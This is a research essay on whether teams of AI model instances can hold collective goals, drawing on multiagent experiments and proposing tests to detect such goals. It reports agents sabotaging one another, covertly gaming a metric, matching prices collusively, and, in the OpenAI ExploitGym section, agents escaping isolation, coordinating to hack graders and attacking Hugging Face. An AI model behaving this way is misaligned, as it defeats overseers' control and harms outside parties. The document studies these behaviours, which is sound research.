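An orchestrator can know the task without representing the collective goal. In most current designs, it receives all the reports and normally knows the task, so it seems to be the obvious owner of any goal the system pursues. But the orchestrator that receives three reports of 1932 is trying to answer the user correctly, and it fails because no subagent has passed on the other date. Routing all the reports through an orchestrator does make collective goals easier to prevent, since an orchestrator that asked for all the dates in each source would break the pattern. That protection is missing when code combines the results, or when the contexts act on the world directly instead of going through a final answer.

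A related objection is that individual goals and messages already explain everything. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, both sides of the philosophical debate accept that we should posit a group mind only when an explanation requires one, and for this reason List and Pettit themselves deny that markets and electorates have attitudes. Pettit replies that patterns in an organised group's behaviour may be as hard to find by studying its members as patterns in a person's behaviour are by studying neurons.

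That reply is weaker for a team of four contexts, because researchers can read every message and rerun any part of the episode. Once they know that the subagents leave out passing remarks, they can predict the answer 1932 without referring to a collective goal. The group description would be useful if it let them correctly predict something new, such as what the system would do after engineers retrained one subagent to report every date. If the other contexts then changed their behaviour so that the answer was still 1932, researchers could not have predicted this from the subagents' old individual habits. If the answer became 1931, those habits would be the better explanation.

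An apparent goal may also be a fixed routine. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result that supports this objection. Roughly, a group can't be a non-trivial agent in a faithful higher-level model if none of its parts would change its rule of behaviour in response to changes elsewhere in the system. The proof also requires that the higher-level model keep all the distinctions in the information the group acts on. For example, three programs that always print the same three reports don't become an agent together, even if the reports are useful.

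In deployment, the weights are fixed, so each context follows a fixed rule from history to output. If we applied the result strictly, it would rule out a collective agent, but it would also rule out a single context as an agent for the same reason. Under a fairer test that includes training, the question is whether the contexts would have learned to leave out the ceremony instead if the same developers had used a reference work that went by the first traffic. If so, their habits responded to the reward, and the system that includes training passes the test. The trained contexts may still be following a routine that a goal-directed process left behind, much as honeybees eat other workers' eggs without any idea of why this behavior evolved.

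Finally, the goal might belong to the designers who wrote the reward. This is convincing when the system does what they intended. If they wanted bridges dated by ceremony and trained a team to do it, their goal explains the result, and the contexts are the means. It is less convincing for the faulty reference work, because the designers wanted correct answers. They are responsible for the reward that made the system agree with the work's errors, but they didn't want that agreement. An unintended effect of a reward isn't automatically the system's goal either, so we can't settle the question by looking at who wrote the reward.

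### Theories of agents made of agents

All these disagreements would be easier to settle with an accepted theory of how smaller agents make up a larger one. Jan Kulveit calls for such a theory in *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a dialogue with Claude. He uses Dennett's test, under which a group is an agent if treating it as one helps to predict its behaviour. In the dialogue's examples, an ant colony and a corporation pass this test, while a random crowd is probably easier to predict from individual behaviour and the physics of crowds. Kulveit is most interested in systems where it is useful to treat both the group and its members as agents.

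Kulveit wants a theory that describes a company and its employees with the same kind of mathematical object. It should allow them to have different beliefs and let one layer have goals about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. He compares the current situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when military strategists and gamblers understood parts of the subject but nobody had put it into mathematics. He doesn't offer such a theory, and he admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes a real superagent.

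One reader doubted that this is the right problem to work on. The reader expected the first very capable AI systems to have components that are poorly described as agents, and thought the key question would still be whether the agent at the top has the right goals. Kulveit replied that the superagent needn't be the most powerful part of a system. In the bridge episode, for instance, the orchestrator has the most control, but a superagent would consist of all four contexts, including the orchestrator. This reply clears up a confusion about levels, but it doesn't show that ascribing goals to the four together would predict anything.

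Another reader suggested a simple mathematical model in which an agent has intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences makes its decision the single best one available. In the example of two subagents that toss coins to choose between two sources, each subagent's coin toss is uniquely best if it believes that the other will follow the same rule as itself. The pair's two tosses can't be uniquely best, because their result is an average over four definite choices, at least one of which must do at least as well as the average. So each subagent can have intent while the pair has none, which is the reverse of a collective goal that no subagent has. The reader called the model extremely simplistic, and a full version would have to deal with messages and with agents that learn.

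Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* starts from conflicts between goals. Ngo had earlier argued that increasingly intelligent AIs might systematise their goals until they maximised one simple thing. He now describes how an AI could resist this if its goals bargained like members of a coalition. He assumes that we can treat an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. He also assumes that the agent has a further goal of making the others more systematic, and that bargaining between them shapes how its goals develop. External incentives affect each side's bargaining strength but don't dominate the agent's behaviour.

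"Subagent" here means a part of one mind, not a context given a task, although Ngo thinks companies and countries can be coalitions in a similar way. His example is the United States, which formed as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

Ngo himself raises an objection to each assumption. The idea that parts of an AI understand their situation is speculative, and it is less plausible for simpler parts. Training may update a network without letting its goals bargain over the result, although he thinks a capable AI could influence its training, for example by selecting the data. Nothing obviously enforces agreements between the parts, so a later version of an agent may break costly promises that a less informed version made. He hopes that an agent would keep its past self's promises so that its future self would keep the ones it makes now, but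 he presents this as a question for research. One commenter complained that the essay gives no details of what a goal is, and Ngo calls the whole idea speculative and vague.

Coalitional agency fits contexts with one shared reward rather badly. The shared reward is an external incentive that dominates the updates, and the contexts have no separate rewards to bargain over. Ngo also mentions Scott Garrabrant's distinction between large agents that form when smaller ones merge and large agents that create subagents from the top down. An orchestrator with its subagents is clearly the second kind. A coalition would be a better description of agents from several companies working on one task with different instructions, as in Moonshot's Claw Groups. Even then, the coalition's goal would probably be a compromise between its members' existing goals, rather than a goal that none of them represented.

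### Is spurious parallelism a collective goal?

If Agent Swarm's orchestrator starts needless subagents to earn a bonus, this spurious parallelism is the orchestrator's own exploit, though the large swarm may look like a collective that has begun to pursue its own growth. With frozen subagents, only the orchestrator's outputs can change in response to the bonus. The habit would remain if engineers replaced every subagent with a different model, but it would disappear if they replaced the orchestrator with one that delegated only when this helped. The orchestrator needn't represent the bonus as a goal, since a simple habit of starting subagents would earn it.

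The answer could change if developers trained every context on a shared score that included bonuses for starting subagents and finishing subtasks. The orchestrator might learn to hand out trivial subtasks, while the subagents learned to declare difficult ones finished after a single search. Each habit would increase the reward from the other, because trivial subtasks earn the bonus for finishing only if the subagents report them as finished, and quick reports do less damage to the final answer if the subtasks didn't matter. We could predict this combination by ascribing to the whole set of contexts a goal of collecting bonuses, even if the orchestrator's plans mentioned only thoroughness and the subagents' reports mentioned only their subtasks.

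Even this wouldn't be a clear collective goal unless the contexts adjusted to each other. Suppose engineers retrained the subagents to admit when they hadn't finished. If the orchestrator kept handing out the same subtasks and the bonuses fell, the original pattern was probably just two compatible bad habits. If it responded by making the subtasks smaller until the subagents could finish them again, the case for a goal would be stronger, but the orchestrator would be doing much of the steering. In a full collective goal, several contexts would share the adjustment, and none of them would keep track of the bonuses.

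## How do groups of model instances behave, and would a collective goal show?

If a set of contexts has a goal of its own, its members should adjust to one another when something gets in the way of that goal. Researchers can look for such adjustments in existing groups of model instances. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with groups of Claude models. It describes no training on a shared reward, so the results show how existing models behave when developers put them together, but not what they would learn from such training.

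### Copies with conflicting instructions

In one experiment, Anthropic started three instances of the same model and told each to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language. At first, no instance had any information about the others. The instances worked for four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 such episodes for each model it tested.

With every model, the instances soon concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and they sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into force (one instance locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), truce (all agreed on a way to stop) and no settlement. Mythos 5 instances reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some of the Mythos 5 truces came only after one instance had won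 by force and then reversed what it had done.

The three instances fought even though they had the same weights. An observer would have predicted a fight by ascribing to each context the goal in its own instructions, but not by ascribing a single goal to the weights. Unlike the two hands in Kulveit's toothpick example, these contexts started with no information about one another.

The weights do help explain how the fights ended, because the share of truces depended heavily on the model. Here they seem to work more like a temperament than an agent with a goal. The instances' separate goals were visible even in the truces. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the instances agreed to a contest between the finished programs. The instance working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned against being caught "metric shopping". The other two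 accepted the result and gave up their original instructions. All three then worked towards the same goal, but they had negotiated it in writing, so each instance had that goal in its context.

### Copies that make the same choice

In another experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, the same name. If we pick two of the 30 at random, the chance that both chose that name is 18/30 × 17/29, or about 35%.

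Here, the weights and the shared opening text predict behaviour better than any group goal does. A group trying to organise its work would need different names, just as two subagents that each cover one source need to pick different ones. Many contexts may do the same thing only because they have the same starting point, and an observer could easily mistake this for coordination. In a further run, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

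A pricing game is harder to interpret. Three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The prices alone don't show whether the agents had a collective goal of high joint profit, because a seller pursuing only its own profit would do the same if it expected the others to match any cut.

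Agents that start with identical contexts can also diverge if they can exchange information. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts assigned to the separate agents. Excluding those, both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so the experiment is better evidence of specialisation than of efficiency.

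Naming one agent the leader does not make it an effective orchestrator. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. One prompt made a single agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, another prescribed teams, and a third let the agents form their own teams. The games were poor in every case, and the choice of prompt made little difference.

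The choice of model strongly affected how the agents worked together. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files but rarely got their changes accepted into the common version. Those on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 edited the same files and had a high rate of accepted changes. A theory that treats the leader as the agent would predict a larger effect from the prompt.

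### Groups that divide the evidence

Anthropic also tested whether a group can use facts that are split among its members. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also received facts of its own, and these separate facts together supported the right one. The agents discussed the question and voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 gave most of their votes to the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every case.

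If four agents each voted by tossing a coin, at least three would choose the better option 31% of the time (5/16). Most of the models therefore did no better than coin tosses, or only slightly better, although their groups had all the evidence they needed.

This is a problem for treating the whole set as the agent. If we assume that each group knows everything its members know, we predict a success rate near 100%, which is far too high for most models. We predict better by looking at what all four histories have in common. The group description works much better for Mythos 5, so whether a set of contexts is a useful unit may depend on the weights, even if the contexts are organised in the same way.

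The experiment tests a group's beliefs more than its goals, since all four agents wanted the better option. The same failure could occur in the bridge episode if a subagent left out a decisive detail.

Telling agents to trust one another more would be a risky remedy. An orchestrator that accepted every report would do better when the evidence is divided, but worse when a subagent is faulty. In a separate test, a listener made decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

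### The agents that gathered at OpenAI

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation between model instances took place at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer security skills, and meant to keep them isolated, but many found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

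Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible to solve in the intended way. They looked for a way to make the grader pass them regardless, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how the grader worked. An AI model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent several labels:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
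|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping peers or the "collective" | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that nearly all the agents joined to get something that might help with their own tasks, and that about a fifth also wanted to help the others.

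Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. This comes closer to altruism than anything contexts with a single shared score can do, because each agent had its own task to lose. But many of these agents believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another prepared a risky experiment but cancelled it because it thought the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others. Some of the sacrifices can therefore be explained by agents calculating that they had little to lose, though other agents described their help as altruistic and expected nothing in return.

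#### Did these agents share a reward?

Wijk and colleagues describe agents that had separate tasks and expected separate scores. The July runs were also evaluations, which measure a model's abilities rather than train it. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in the agents' earlier training, but an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that developers had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it.

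In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first such messages to training runs in May. In one run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI trained the internal research model while agents were using these improvised message boards. If notes sometimes brought help, training each agent on its own score could have reinforced looking for notes and making requests. It would have reinforced answering other agents' requests much less, unless answering brought help in return. The investigation doesn't establish whether the models had ever trained on a shared reward, so we can't learn from the incident what such a reward produces.

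#### Was the group an agent?

In some respects, the group behaved like an organisation. Its members divided the work, handed out assignments and gave one another the right to veto plans. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

The group could also recover when a member failed. In one team, a file that everyone needed disappeared, and the agent responsible for it didn't answer. Another agent announced that it would replace the file unless someone objected, waited, and then replaced it. We would expect a group agent to correct itself this way, but the agent that stepped in had the team's plan in its own history. The larger aim of getting past the grader also appeared throughout the agents' reasoning, so at least some individual contexts represented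 the goal.

Similar weights probably made cooperation easier. Agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without one copying the other.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. The coordinators might have held the effort together, but many ordinary members stopped too, and the attack hadn't produced the information the agents were seeking. Separating these explanations would have required removing only the coordinators.

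The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. The investigators warn that the resulting summaries may exaggerate how well coordinated the activity was, which matters for any claim about group agency.

### Measuring what only the group predicts

Reading transcripts leaves a lot to interpretation, so a statistical test would be useful. Christoph Riedl proposes one in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* and tries it on a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many are in the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

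Suppose ten agents must make guesses that add up to 135, and each repeatedly guesses the middle of the remaining range. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The last two totals are 130 and 140, and no whole number chosen by all ten can give 135. They can win if five guess 13 and five guess 14, but nothing in the game determines who should guess which. Riedl simulated agents that follow this midpoint rule exactly, and they generally won only when the target was divisible by the number of agents.

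Randomness helps copies that have no other way to differ. In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of winning by about 50%, while each extra agent lowered them by about 8%.

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 ten-agent games with each of three prompts. The first, plain prompt explained the game. The second also gave each agent a *persona*, a short description of an invented person. The third included both the personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

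The test uses *mutual information*, written I(*A*; *B*), which measures in bits how much learning *A* reduces our uncertainty about *B*. Riedl's main score is

*S* = I(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(*X*ₖₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*ₖₜ is how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target. The score *S* is positive if the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when each is measured alone and the results are added. Suppose the present error determines whether the next total will be too high or too low (one bit of information), and no single guess helps predict this. Then *S* = 1. If two agents' guesses each determine it too, *S* = 1 − 2 = −1, because the formula subtracts the same information twice.

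A group could get a positive score by chance, particularly in a short game. Riedl therefore compared each group's data with shuffled versions, including some that broke the timing between agents and others that mixed up which agent had made which guess.

About 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the usual 5% threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. When Riedl combined all the groups, however, the evidence for joint information was very strong with every prompt. So the method may detect joint information across a large collection of groups, but it can't reliably identify a single group that has it.

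A related measure captures how much two agents' guesses together reveal about their next guesses that neither agent's guesses reveal alone. By this measure, 37% of groups passed with the plain prompt, 44% with personas, and only 18% with the instruction to think about others. Yet that instruction was the only prompt under which three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error, and it produced the most distinct individual roles. The three prompts didn't differ significantly in how often the groups won.

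The findings also depend on details of the analysis. In one check, Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two. Only the groups told to think about others then passed a strict comparison with the simulated rule-followers. When the comparison removed only steady trends over time, the pattern reversed.

Joint information is not the same as a goal. Riedl told the agents in every prompt to help the group reach the hidden number, so the goal was in each agent's context from the start. He also warns against treating the measure as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since similar patterns arise in very simple systems.

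The bridge episode shows how a group can have joint information without a common aim. Suppose each of the three subagents independently leaves out the traffic date half the time, and the orchestrator answers 1932 only when all three leave it out. Together, the three reports determine the answer, so they carry 0.54 bits of information about it. Each report alone carries 0.14 bits, which gives 0.41 bits for all three. The other 0.13 bits exist only in the combination and come from the rule the orchestrator uses to combine the reports, even though no subagent takes the others into account.

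The opposite mistake is also possible. If all three subagents always leave out the traffic date, the answer is always 1932. There is then no uncertainty to reduce, so every term in the formula is zero. This measure would therefore fail to detect the goal of a system that achieved it every time.

### Changing one part at a time

To find a goal in a system that always reaches the same end, researchers have to disturb it and see whether it recovers. Changing a prompt and giving Anthropic's three conflicting instructions are both disturbances, but neither experiment tested whether a group would keep pursuing an end that its instructions didn't mention. The team that learned to agree with the faulty reference work would suit this test, because it is only instructed to give the year when a bridge opened to traffic.

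In the earlier example, each of the three subagents leaves out the traffic date 90% of the time, and all three do so in 73% of episodes. Suppose researchers replace one of them with a model that leaves it out only 10% of the time. If the other contexts behave as before, and the system answers 1932 only when all three omit the date, the rate of 1932 answers should fall to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. That is about four answers in 50 reruns. If the researchers still see about 36, something in the system has compensated for the change.

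When one of several parallel subagents is replaced, the others can't compensate within that round if they can't exchange messages, because the replacement's report never enters their histories. Only the orchestrator can respond, for instance by dismissing the unusual report or sending out new briefs. This limits where a collective goal could show up. Several contexts can share the work of correction if the design has a shared file or repeated rounds, but they have almost no opportunity to do so in a single round of isolated subagents.

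The team that dates 200 bridges from a shared list of sources would therefore make a better test. Researchers could replace the context that deletes unusual sources with one that never deletes anything. Suppose the remaining contexts then avoided those sources or stopped adding similar ones, and the team went back to ceremony dates. Several contexts would then have adjusted toward the same end. If the list instead filled up with traffic dates, the old pattern depended on one context's habit.

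The researchers change one brief, telling the local-history subagent to report every date it finds and what happened on it. If it does, its behaviour follows its instructions, as the behaviour of Anthropic's three competing instances did. If it still leaves out the traffic date, the cause is probably a disposition in the weights. They could check this by giving the same brief to a fresh context outside the team.

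Researchers can test whether the orchestrator's statement of the goal guides the team by deleting it and letting the episode continue. For example, the orchestrator might have written in its plan that answer keys usually use the year of the ceremony. If the team answers 1931 after that sentence is deleted, the sentence was probably guiding it. If the team still answers 1932, researchers should check whether the orchestrator has written the sentence again, which would suggest that it can work out the goal from its weights and the rest of its history. Even if it hasn't, the goal may remain in the model's internal activity, which deleting text doesn't remove.

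Researchers could keep the briefs, files and rules for passing messages, but run every context on another model that wasn't trained on the faulty grader. If the preference for ceremony dates disappears, it depended on the original weights. If it remains, it comes from the organisation or the sources, and running a single agent on the same sources would help to tell which.

| Unit that the results would favour | What researchers would see |
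|---|---|
| A single context | Its behaviour follows its own brief, and the others don't make up for a change in it |
| The orchestrator | It restores the old result after a subagent changes, and this stops when researchers remove or replace the orchestrator |
| The weights | Fresh contexts show the same tendency outside the team, and it disappears when another model runs every context |
| The whole set | Several contexts adjust to restore the old result, none of them represents it, and their separate habits don't predict the adjustment |

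One recovery would not be enough to show that the team as a whole has a goal. Fixed habits can be enough to overcome obstacles that were common in training, so researchers should also test the team on new ones, such as a source in an unfamiliar language or a bridge that had two ceremonies. They would also need to rerun the unchanged team, because sampled outputs vary and chance could look like a correction.

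The results may also be mixed. An orchestrator might detect half the problems while a tendency in the weights handles the rest. In that case, reporting how much each part contributes would be more accurate than crediting only one.

### Linking a goal to the shared reward

Even a clear result from these tests would not show that the shared reward produced the goal. Models learn from human writing about teams, markets and conflicts, and developers train them for individual tasks before any joint training begins. The price-fixing and the truces in Anthropic's experiments could come from any of these sources.

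Researchers would need to compare versions of one model that differ only in their joint training. One version would have no joint training, another would train on a single score for the whole episode, and a third would train on a separate score for each context. All the scores would come from a grader with the same deliberate error. Researchers would then introduce obstacles that were absent from training and check whether the instances adjust their behavior towards what the error rewards.

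If correction shared between several contexts appeared only after training on the single score, this would be good evidence that shared credit had produced it. If it also appeared after training on separate scores, the grader's error would matter more than how the software divided the credit. If the untrained version already behaved this way, neither kind of training would be needed to explain it.

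WideSeek-R1 would be a practical place to start, because it uses a single score to train one small model in every role. Xu and colleagues have already run its trained and original versions in different roles, which is close to the replacement test. But they measured how accurate the tables were. To look for a collective goal, they would have to train the system with a faulty grader and record which errors it returned to after each replacement.
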